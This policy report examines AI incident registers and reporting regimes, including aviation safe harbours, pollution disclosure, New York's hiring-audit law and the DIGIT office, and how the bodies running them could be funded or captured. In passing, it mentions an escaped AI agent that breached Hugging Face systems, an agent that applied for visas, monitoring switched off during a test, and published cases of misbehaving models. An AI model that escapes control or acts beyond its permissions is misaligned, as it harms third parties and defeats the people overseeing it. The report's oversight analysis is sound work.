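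NASA receives about 100,000 aviation safety reports a year and has collected more than two million, including many near misses that no inspector would have seen. Nobody verifies most of them. Pilots file partly to gain protection from FAA penalties, so a rise in reports of one kind of mistake may only mean that the FAA has started to punish it. NASA warns users not to calculate accident rates from the totals, and no one can use the database to hold a particular airline responsible.

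Aviation can accept that last limit because it has a separate, public process for accidents. Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately, and the board investigates and publishes a full report that names the airline and the aircraft. Under federal law, people who sue for damages can't use the board's conclusions as evidence, but they can use the facts its investigators collected. This lets investigators write frankly without deciding the lawsuit, and the victims' families still learn what happened.

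### A safe harbour for AI companies

NASA's method would not work for AI companies, though it would suit their employees better. One pilot is easy to hide among hundreds of thousands, but only six companies made the December pledges, and anyone who follows the news would recognise the company behind an anonymous entry about an agent that applied for visas. An engineer who discovers that someone switched off the monitoring of a test is in much the same position as the pilot, and could report it to a body that has no power to fine the company and no reason to reveal who called.

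Companies need a different kind of protection, and the administration has begun to offer it. In November the task force advised agencies to limit the liability of companies that report incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. A White House memo dated 7 December gives federal agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats, including incidents that companies have no duty to disclose. Agencies are to review their rules and propose ways to reduce the legal risk of reporting, according to Stan (2026) in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*. Companies would still have to fix whatever they report.

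The memo is limited as a way to get reports about AI because a president can tell federal agencies to hold back but cannot use a memo to stop a victim or a state attorney general from suing. Congress could block such suits, and a 2015 law already protects companies that share threat data with the government, but that law was due to expire in December, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*.

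The other weakness is that a safe harbour attracts reports only if staying silent is risky. Pilots report because they may lose their licence if they don't. An AI company that keeps quiet about an escaped agent breaks no general federal law, so the offer makes reporting a little safer without making silence any riskier. The October demand had the opposite fault because it threatened companies but offered them nothing for an honest account. A statute could combine a fine for silence with protection for a prompt and complete report.

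The protection should cover the developer's analysis but not the facts, as aviation accident rules do. Within days, the developer would publish a short notice with the model's name, what the agent did and to whom, the three dates and the repair under way. It would then give an investigator a full account of the causes, including its own mistakes. Claimants could not use that account as evidence of fault, but courts could still obtain the original logs, because those exist whether or not anyone writes a report. The developer would lose the protection if it reported late, left something out, or failed to carry out the promised repair.

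Victims' lawyers would object that they lose the most useful document, and companies would object that even a short notice invites a lawsuit. Both are right to some extent. Without the protection, though, companies would probably never write that document in the same form. The notice is needed because Hugging Face cannot protect its users unless it knows that an agent has been inside its systems. Unrepaired weaknesses are a good reason to delay parts of a notice, and a fixed limit of perhaps 90 days would keep the delay from becoming permanent.

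Labs can already share safety information with each other confidentially. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Exactly how they use it is unclear. The agreement may well help the companies learn from each other, but it gives governments and victims nothing.

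### What the public can read today

| Regime | Available to the public in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Nothing |
| EU, general-purpose models | No incident reports, only what the Commission chooses to mention, such as OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face |
| California | No incident reports, which the state's public records law does not cover; the first yearly summary is due in 2027 |
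| New York and Illinois | Nothing, as the duties have not begun |
| US federal measures | The voluntary practices and the companies' pledges, but no incident reports |

California's first summary may contain little information. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the state's definition, so the office may receive very few reports. The law also requires it to combine the reports and remove identifying details.

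What the public knows about these incidents therefore comes mainly from companies, victims, outside researchers and the press. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI introduced its own framework for publishing cases of misbehaving models, along with six new cases. It had published 19 cases by 16 October, according to Fortune. Anthropic's reports are also detailed, and both companies have disclosed more to the public than any of these laws would have required. But each company decides which cases to include and how to describe them, and its competitors need not use the same categories. Someone comparing the companies could easily conclude from the length of OpenAI's list that its agents are the most dangerous, which may not be true.

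## Do public records change what AI companies and agencies do?

Publishing register entries, test results and incident reports is meant to change behavior. Few people have measured whether it does so with AI. Economists have studied disclosure laws in other fields for decades, though, and much of their work concerns an American pollution law.

### What the factories reported

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Two years later, the US Congress passed a law on chemical emergencies that also required manufacturers to report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they released. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes each factory's figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, which sets no limits on releases.

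Between 1988 and 1995, reported releases and waste transfers of about 330 chemicals fell by 45 percent, or 1.3 billion pounds. Fung and O'Rourke's *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up* suggested that the Toxics Release Inventory, which cost the EPA about $23 million a year, might be the most successful environmental regulation of its decade. The EPA reports a further fall of 54 percent from 1998 to 2023.

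It is harder to say how much of the reduction was real. Companies estimate their releases instead of measuring them. In the 1990s the EPA inspected about 3 percent of firms a year, and up to a third of the factories that should have filed did not. An enforcement drive in Minnesota found many of the missing firms, but most were small polluters and hardly changed the totals. Some factories also cut their reported waste without any physical change, for example by relabelling on-site recycling as "in-process recovery".

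In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' figures with readings from the EPA's own air monitors, which did not always show drops similar to those the companies reported. They also checked the first digits of the companies' figures. In many sets of naturally occurring numbers, about 30 percent start with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent with a 9. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not follow this pattern, which suggests that the factories were not estimating those releases accurately.

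Reporting thresholds also distort the data. Bennear (2008) examined this problem in *What do we really know?*, using data from Massachusetts. Suppose a factory must report a chemical only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. It cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,500, and its releases fall from 1,000 pounds to 900. Its releases have fallen by 10 percent, but its reported releases drop from 1,000 pounds to nothing.

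The economist Linda Bui studied oil refineries in states with different rules on toxic chemicals and concluded that publicity may have contributed to the reported decline in releases but was not the only cause. Factories probably did cut their releases, but by less than 45 percent, and ordinary regulation was partly responsible.

Publishing a figure also doesn't mean that anybody checks it. ProPublica sent a reporter to look into an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland, and the data behind it turned out to be false. The data had been public on the EPA's website without leading to any outcry or enforcement.

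### Five questions to ask of any disclosure rule

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, compared eight American disclosure systems, including company accounts, nutrition labels and warnings about workplace hazards. They concluded that disclosure works only when the information becomes part of the routine decisions of both the people who use it and the companies that supply it. Users change what they do, companies notice, and companies then change too. That cycle can be turned into five questions:

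1. Do the readers learn something they did not know?
2. Does it reach them while they are making a decision that it affects?
3. Can they act on it, for instance by going elsewhere?
4. Does the company notice what they do?
5. Is improving the company's easiest response, or is it easier to hide the problem or redefine it?

The hygiene grades that Los Angeles County has made restaurants post since 1998 do well on all five. Diners see the grade at the door and can eat elsewhere. The owner notices the lost customers and knows what to clean. An inspector assigns the grade, so the owner can't redefine it.

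The Toxics Release Inventory's results are more mixed. Few people consult it when choosing a home. But every factory reports in pounds, so a newspaper or campaign group can rank the worst polluters in a state, and managers feared appearing on such lists. The inventory is weak on the fifth question, as the relabelled recycling shows. The patent libraries, which increased invention nearby, easily pass the first three questions because inventors went there for exact technical facts they could use at once.

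For most AI registers, the answer to the second question is no, because nobody points affected people to the entries. The registers also lack a common unit like the pound, so no newspaper could rank the entries in the Dutch register by the harm the systems do.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for race and sex bias in the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios. If a tool passes 50 of 100 white applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants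 about the tool. The city keeps no central collection of the audits.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University and colleagues asked 155 students to act as job seekers in October and November 2023. The students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each, and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

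The researchers could not say that any employer had broken the law, although about 95 percent might appear to have done so. An employer might not use such a tool, might still be waiting for an auditor, or might have sent its notice by email. Most importantly, the law covers a tool only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets this test, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

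The compliance rate depends on how many of the 267 employers used a covered tool, which is unknown. If 20 percent did, about 53 should have posted an audit, and the 14 that posted one make the rate 26 percent. If 90 percent did, the rate is 6 percent. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can't tell how many employers complied.

The published audits looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, although auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fail that rule. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad result, since the fine for not posting is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. The law does not forbid using a tool with a ratio of 0.7, but publishing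 that ratio gives claimants evidence for a discrimination suit that could cost far more than the fine.

One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply with the law. It is unknown whether this helped applicants, because nobody audits the human recruiters who replaced the software.

### The regulator that waited for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In June 2025 its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told city councillors that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources when the law passed, and had not received many complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

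State auditors found one reason for the lack of complaints. When they called the city's helpline posing as complainants, 75 percent of the calls were misrouted, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

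The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches. There was no official register, so the department had taken the names from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. Those lists contained companies that had posted audits, so the review could not catch an employer that had posted nothing.

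The department accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to investigate all of the 17 possible breaches, to research why complaints were so rare, or to set up a way of finding offenders without complaints. It cited limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. That argument is circular, because a department that relies on complaints and loses most of them will see little evidence.

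This may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a new commissioner, a larger budget and staff, and a research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The law firm advises clients to inventory their hiring tools now.

### What a central register would have fixed

*Null Compliance* recommends that employers file audits in one place and in a standard format. The table lists that recommendation alongside the problems in New York.

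| Problem | Would a central register have solved it? |
|---|---|
| Students who could not find an audit had clicked through 19 pages on average | Yes |
| One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 | Yes, if the office kept old versions |
| The audits left out 20 percent of ratios because the groups were too small | Partly, as the office could pool figures from employers with the same tool |
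| Employers decide whether the law covers them | No |
| A bad result invites a lawsuit | No, and it would be easier for claimants to find |

A register would solve the fourth problem only with two further rules. One would make the law cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer claims to give the score, as *Null Compliance* also proposes. The other would require every employer above a certain size to file something, even if only a statement that it uses no such tool. An employer that filed nothing would then be breaking the law, and a whistleblower could disprove a false statement.

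A register that relies on honest filing still needs someone to check the filings. New York City lists its agencies' AI tools in a single annual report, but state auditors have criticised the city for depending on the agencies to report those tools themselves (City & State, August 2026).

Newer state laws in Connecticut and Illinois rely on notices to applicants rather than published audits. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes the Connecticut law, effective from October 2027, which requires employers to give applicants the tool's trade name, its purpose, and the kinds and sources of data it uses. Illinois had postponed its detailed rules as of June. A notice reaches applicants at the right moment, which New York's audits rarely did, but it gives them nothing to compare. The trade name in a Connecticut notice would be far more useful if applicants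 could look it up in a register of test results.

### From record to consequence

In a few cases, researchers can trace what happened after a record became public. The clearest measurements come from a test set built by researchers rather than a state. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the results of testing three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament, and they named the companies. About seven months after publication, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test and added two companies.

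| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The companies that the researchers had named improved greatly, while Amazon and Kairos, which they had not named, were still about as inaccurate as the named companies had once been. Nobody knows Amazon's and Kairos's earlier error rates, so this isn't a controlled comparison, and a company could have tuned its program to a small public test set. The results are still good evidence that publishing comparable error rates alongside companies' names leads those companies to improve.

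American crash reports have had direct effects too. In October 2024 the road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after its staff found four crashes in the crash-report database that had happened in glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its crash reports, and later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and a further $500,000 to settle a criminal charge over a false report. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits by then, so the record did not reveal the accident, but the duty to file made the omission punishable.

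In other well-known cases, journalists or litigants exposed or challenged the system before a public register listed it. In 2020, Britain's Home Office dropped a tool that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality, after a migrants' charity and the legal group Foxglove took the department to court. The UK had no algorithm register at the time. Parents, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament exposed the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and the national register opened almost two years after the government resigned over the scandal. In the United States, 404 Media revealed in June 2025 that immigration officers were using a face recognition app called Mobile Fortify. The federal inventory for 2025 later named the vendor, NEC, which was useful to anyone who wanted to question the company.

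The AI Incident Database will nearly always fall into this second group because it relies on published sources, though its entries could still serve as evidence in a later case.

These cases are examples, so they can't show how often a record has an effect. The people who run registers usually count entries, not the inquiries, corrections or withdrawals that follow. A researcher could follow a random sample of entries for two years, ask each agency what it had changed and why, and compare those changes with changes to similar systems outside the register. Without such a study, a lack of reported effects is weak evidence about whether a register has any. Most government registers are only a few years old, and if an agency abandons a dubious tool to avoid describing it in public, the register won't show that effect.

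### Can publicity replace rules?

Fung and O'Rourke argued that public disclosure can change what companies do. Under ordinary regulation, experts set an acceptable level of pollution, and a factory that meets it has little reason to do better. When pollution data is public, the acceptable level is whatever informed citizens will tolerate, and citizens keep shifting their attention to whichever factory is currently the worst. Disclosure is attractive for AI because nobody agrees on an acceptable error rate and products change faster than regulations.

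Their evidence was that the inventory's chemicals declined much faster than industrial pollutants covered by the Clean Air Act, two of which rose by about 5 percent. They admitted the comparison was rough, because many of those pollutants come from burning fuel and are harder to replace, and because other laws already limited many of the inventory's chemicals.

*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* compares several disclosure programmes and concludes that the most promising ones work through law, and that persuasion and market pressure do not drive the improvements. Bui's refineries and Cruise fit this view. Publicity alone did work on IBM and Microsoft, but they had reputations to protect and customers who care about accuracy.

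The argument for publicity is weaker for Ana, the refused tenant, than for people who live near a factory. Neighbors can see the factory, meet each other and campaign, but rejected applicants don't know one another, and the screening company's customers are landlords. Landlords might switch tools if a register showed that theirs turned away many people who would have paid their rent, because they would be losing money. Some would not care if it turned away more Black applicants without turning away more good payers. Publicity could therefore reduce errors that cost landlords money, but errors that hurt only applicants need a legal limit.

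*Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes disclosure as a tool governments use when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. A limit on hiring tools would be fairly practical, since auditors in New York City already calculate the tools' impact ratios. The city could ban tools with impact ratios below 0.8 unless the employer shows that it needs them. But if employers could still decide for themselves whether the law covers them, a ban would give them another reason to say it doesn't.

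## Who should run and pay for these services, and who could gain control of them?

New York City left the enforcement of its hiring law to a consumer department that had no expertise in AI and received no new money. New York State, by contrast, will have a financial regulator keep a register of the largest AI developers and receive their incident reports. The developers will pay for this work, and the attorney general will bring most of the lawsuits.

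### Seven possible operators

The ratings below are judgements, and a well-drafted law could improve most of them.

| Operator | Power to compel | Technical skill | Trust of those who report | Openness | Survival of a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, such as New York's Department of Financial Services | Strong | Has to hire it | Low, as it can fine them | Limited by secrecy rules | Good, if a statute created the office |
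| Standards agency, such as NIST | None | High | High | High | Uncertain, as each government resets its priorities |
| Security agency, such as CISA or the NSA | Partial | High for cyberattacks, low for discrimination | Mixed | Low | Uncertain for CISA, good for the NSA |
| National library or archive | Strong for published works | High for preservation, low for testing | High | High for catalogues, low for contents | Very good |
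| Contractor, such as MITRE | None | High | High | Depends on the contract | Lasts as long as the contract |
| Non-profit foundation, such as the Responsible AI Collaborative | None | Varies | Good among researchers, weak among companies | High | Good, if donors stay |
| International body, such as the OECD | None over companies | Moderate | Moderate | High | Very good |

No operator does well on every criterion, mainly because companies are wary of any body that can punish them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and rail. They found that a single system rarely succeeds both at helping an industry learn from its mistakes and at punishing them, and suggest running a separate system for each purpose.

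New York has only partly separated collecting incident reports from penalizing developers. Its new office, DIGIT, collects the reports, and the attorney general can seek the large penalties. But DIGIT may pass any incident report to the attorney general, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so a developer's lawyers will write every report knowing that a prosecutor might read it. DIGIT must also take reports from the public, which gives it a source that developers do not control.

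In *Message Incoming* (2024), Croxton, Robusto and colleagues chose NIST to run a national incident hub because it works closely with companies and does not punish them. They thought CISA lacked the expertise to deal with discrimination or chemical weapons. But NIST takes instructions from the president. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's guide to AI risks. An incident database at NIST could lose its category for racial bias in the same way.

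A contractor can pay its staff more than a government office can. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre that could recruit from the same pools as industry and still stay independent of commercial interests. But such a centre depends on its government contract. The CVE programme, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities that MITRE runs from a centre of this type, came within hours of losing its contract in 2025.

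Several operators can share the work if one of them combines the results. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, which estimated that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91 percent of those involving commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent. For AI, a regulator could take the compulsory reports, a body with no power to punish could take the voluntary ones, and a library could keep permanent copies of whatever the two publish.

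### The federal database that Congress has not built

Croxton and colleagues proposed a voluntary, confidential hub for reporting AI incidents, which they estimated would cost $10–25 million a year. Companies, researchers and whistleblowers could report to it, and those who let it share redacted versions of their reports would get earlier or fuller access to other people's reports. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation repeated the proposal to the new Congress in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025). In its *Policy Recommendations*, the group argued that a statutory mandate and federal money would give people confidence that the hub would last.

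ARI named the National Vulnerability Database as one successful model, although the database's analysts had almost stopped work in February 2024. A mandate can guarantee that a database exists, but the database also needs analysts.

In 2025 The Future Society, a non-profit, called for a national AI incident database with some compulsory reporting. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, while reporting near misses and ordinary failures would be voluntary. The Center for Data Innovation, the Federation of American Scientists and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI have also supported the idea of a national database.

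Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected in the same article that sweeping requirements would burden developers and the businesses that use their systems, and might produce little useful information. He preferred to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities, and warned that reports could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that participation would protect companies in court, because a company that learned from other people's incidents and improved its product would have evidence that it had been diligent.

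Thierer is right about the burden if the law uses a vague definition, since staff would then file everything to be safe. But California already has the narrow kind of rule he prefers, and it didn't cover the breach of Hugging Face. Jeanmarie's argument works for a company that read about a fault and fixed it, but if the company did nothing, the claimant's best evidence would be that it had read about the fault. That would help victims, but it won't persuade the company's lawyers to take part.

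In June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would have to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create the first federal register of frontier developers, which would be public and include details of their owners, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Neither bill had become law by early December.

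### The case for independent bodies

Some people would give much of the work to organisations outside government. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that most expertise in frontier model safety is inside the companies that build the models, but that evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and cybersecurity and audit firms, already have much of what independent checks would need. It adds that insurers can't easily cover catastrophic AI risks until someone they trust has assessed those risks.

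An article in Lawfare recommends that AI follow an encouraging precedent from car safety. Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes the ratings. They lose money when people are badly hurt, so they want accurate results. No legislature had to order the institute to start, and a new government can't easily shut it down.

The comparison fails on access because the institute can buy any car from a dealer, but nobody can buy an AI model that a company is still testing. The worst known incidents of 2026 involved such tests. The strongest small evaluators depend on whatever access they can negotiate, according to Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which supports a bill to license independent verifiers. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that many assessors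 are also so small that they depend on money from the companies they assess. Anthropic has proposed licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping around for evaluators, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

With those safeguards, independent bodies could test models well, but they could not make a company admit to an incident. Eight of the nine industries that Wei and Heim studied have reporting systems other than independent databases. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI called companies' voluntary reports insufficient and asked for compulsory reports backed by power to investigate. Even Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, wants governments to collect the statistics. He told Bloomberg Government that without those statistics, people will blame careful companies for the harm done by the most careless.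 His database is still worth keeping because government ministers cannot shut it down.

### What 5,000 reports a year would cost

Suppose an office receives 5,000 reports a year, slightly fewer than NHTSA expects on driverless vehicles, and an analyst needs six hours to read each one, call the sender, check the evidence and write the public entry.

5,000 × 6 = 30,000 hours

After leave, training and meetings, a full-time analyst has about 1,650 hours a year for this work. The office therefore needs about 18 analysts, who cost $3.6 million at $200,000 each, including overheads.

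If one report in a hundred deserves a 400-hour investigation, the 50 investigations will take 20,000 hours, or another 12 people. The total of 30 staff and $6 million is still below the range that Croxton and colleagues gave, so there is money left for lawyers, secure computers and expert testers.

The legal definition of an incident affects how many analysts the office needs much more than their speed does. If developers had to report every odd action by their agents and sent in 30,000 reports a year, the office would need 109 analysts before it investigated anything, whereas under California's definition it might need one. In September 2026, a little over three months before its duties begin, DIGIT had just announced its first full-time employee.

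### Who should pay

An annual budget from the legislature is the simplest way to fund such an office. It costs small firms nothing, and voters can hold somebody responsible for it. But a hostile government can cut the money in a single year without repealing the law.

Filing fees are a poor way to fund an incident database. To raise $3.6 million from 5,000 reports, the office would have to charge $720 for each, and few people would pay that to report somebody else's mistake. Fees suit a register better, since a company that wants to sell its product has a reason to pay. The fee should not depend on what the office decides, for the reasons shown by the patent office's history.

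An endowment is a sum that the office invests, spending only the returns. If the office can safely spend 4 percent of the endowment each year, it needs $90 million to pay 18 analysts, or $150 million to pay all 30 staff. An endowment gives the office the most protection from politicians, but it leaves the public with little power over the office if it becomes lazy or biased. Many of the donors who could afford to fund an endowment also made their money from AI.

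New York charges developers for the cost of running its law. Under the section *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), the Department of Financial Services divides all direct and indirect costs among the large frontier developers, which are companies that train models above the law's computing threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A developer that has not paid may not offer a frontier model in the state. DIGIT can also fine a company $1,000 for each day without a filing, but even a full year of fines, $365,000, is a small sum for a company of that size. The attorney general's penalties are more serious and can reach millions of dollars.

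The levy avoids the patent office's problem, because developers owe the same total whatever DIGIT decides about them. However, the section does not specify what each company's "pro rata" share is proportional to, which matters to the smaller payers. If six companies split $3.6 million equally, each would pay $600,000, which is 0.12 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and about a thousandth of a percent for one with $50 billion. The levy does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so other state money must have paid for DIGIT's first months. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

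### How industry could gain control

Companies can influence an office before it opens by shaping what they must report to it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required them to report a model acting without a user's request, or the escape of its weights, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even when nobody was hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the final version uses California's much narrower definition of a reportable incident.

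Her objection had some merit, since matching California saves companies from following two definitions. But the industry was also applying pressure. In November 2025 a political fund backed by AI investors announced that it would spend against Alex Bores, one of the Act's two sponsors, in his campaign for Congress. Moran's federal bill would bring companies into the process formally, because the Commerce Department would have to consult developers when it set the reporting thresholds. Officials need that advice because they can't write a workable threshold without knowing what developers can detect, but the risk of developers gaining too much influence over the thresholds is greatest when nobody else advises officials.

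Companies also supply most of the information. Large developers assess the catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and every three months they must send DIGIT their own summary of those assessments. An office with only a few staff would struggle to tell whether an assessment was thorough or just well written.

The final danger is that companies hire the staff, as patent firms hired the examiners who had been generous to them. People already commonly move between government and AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and then joined Anthropic. Marc Gilman, DIGIT's deputy director and first full-time employee, was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Neither move is evidence of favouritism, and Theta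 Lake is not one of the developers Gilman will oversee. An office that refused to hire people with ties to the industry would have few other candidates.

### How a government could gain control

Governments can leave their own systems out of public registers, as the US inventory does with military and intelligence uses. New York's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so if a military use of a frontier model went badly wrong, the developer might not have to tell DIGIT.

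A government can also favour its own country's companies, or punish one that it dislikes. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and gave it the job of guarding American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation. Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department would also receive the incident reports. In early 2026 the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models. A company in such a dispute would hesitate to send a candid account of its failures to Emil Michael, the Department of War under secretary who is designing the federal reporting process.

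Governments can also take down records or keep them secret. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission took down several posts about AI from the previous administration, including one from 2023 that summarised consumers' complaints about AI products. The voluntary federal practices of October 2026 call for labs to share incidents with the NSA as well as NIST and CISA, Hoefer notes, and an intelligence agency publishes very little of what it receives. There is no public evidence so far that officials have classified an AI incident report, but outsiders would not normally know if they had.

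A national government can also stop state governments from keeping records. President Trump's order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a draft bill from two members of the House would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A White House official told Newsday that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. Companies have a fair complaint about having to follow many different rules, but if Congress overrode New York's law without creating a federal register, the public would lose the list of developers.

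### How large firms could gain from the cost

A rule that costs every firm the same amount helps the largest firms. Grabowicz and colleagues favour a public register but warn against compulsory licences, which they say would mainly hold back small developers, including academics and open-source programmers. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) predicts that compulsory federal vetting would harm competition and do little for security.

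Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The following month David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. The accusation doesn't fit the law well, because SB 53 places its heaviest duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million, which includes Anthropic and excludes nearly all of its smaller rivals. New York's levy has the same revenue threshold. The evidence for this danger is therefore weaker than for the other two, at least under the state laws.

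A laboratory can spend billions of dollars on training before it sells anything, so a revenue threshold alone could exempt it from the heavier duties. The FRONTIER Act would prevent this by also counting spending on AI development. If legislators later add compulsory tests or licences, they will need to check the cost for small firms again.

### Safeguards and their price

The costs in the table assume the office with 5,000 reports a year.

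| Danger | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Companies set the thresholds | Board seats for affected people, small developers and independent researchers, with no majority for the companies | Pay for members whose employers do not cover their time; slower decisions |
| Companies supply the only data | Outside auditors recheck a random 5 percent of reports against company logs | 1,500 hours a year, or about one more analyst |
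| Companies hire the staff | Outside auditors compare how officials treated their later employers with how colleagues did | Several years of data before a pattern shows |
| A government hides its own systems | Auditors who answer to the legislature inspect the secret entries and publish a count | Auditors with security clearance, who are scarce |
| A government favours or punishes a company | Publication by default, with reasons for each decision | At one hour of redaction per report, three more staff |
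| A government cuts, classifies or deletes | Funding fixed in statute, and mirrored copies elsewhere | Less control over a bad office; more places for a thief to try |
| Large firms welcome the cost | A levy in proportion to revenue, with small firms exempt | A budget that depends on a few payers |

If an office publishes entries by default and offers the public ones as a file that anyone can download each week, libraries and journalists will hold copies that no minister can recall. The Internet Archive, for example, had saved the posts that the Federal Trade Commission removed. Mistakes also spread this way, so the office must publish corrections in the same file. Even then, someone wrongly named in a report may never get every copy changed.

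Confidential reports need a different arrangement, and New York's law already provides a partial one. DIGIT may accept reports that follow a federal standard at least as strict as its own, but developers must send DIGIT a copy of whatever they send to the federal government. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could share such reports securely through a platform that financial regulators already use. Given the theft at the British Library, keeping two or three well-protected copies would be wiser than keeping fifty.
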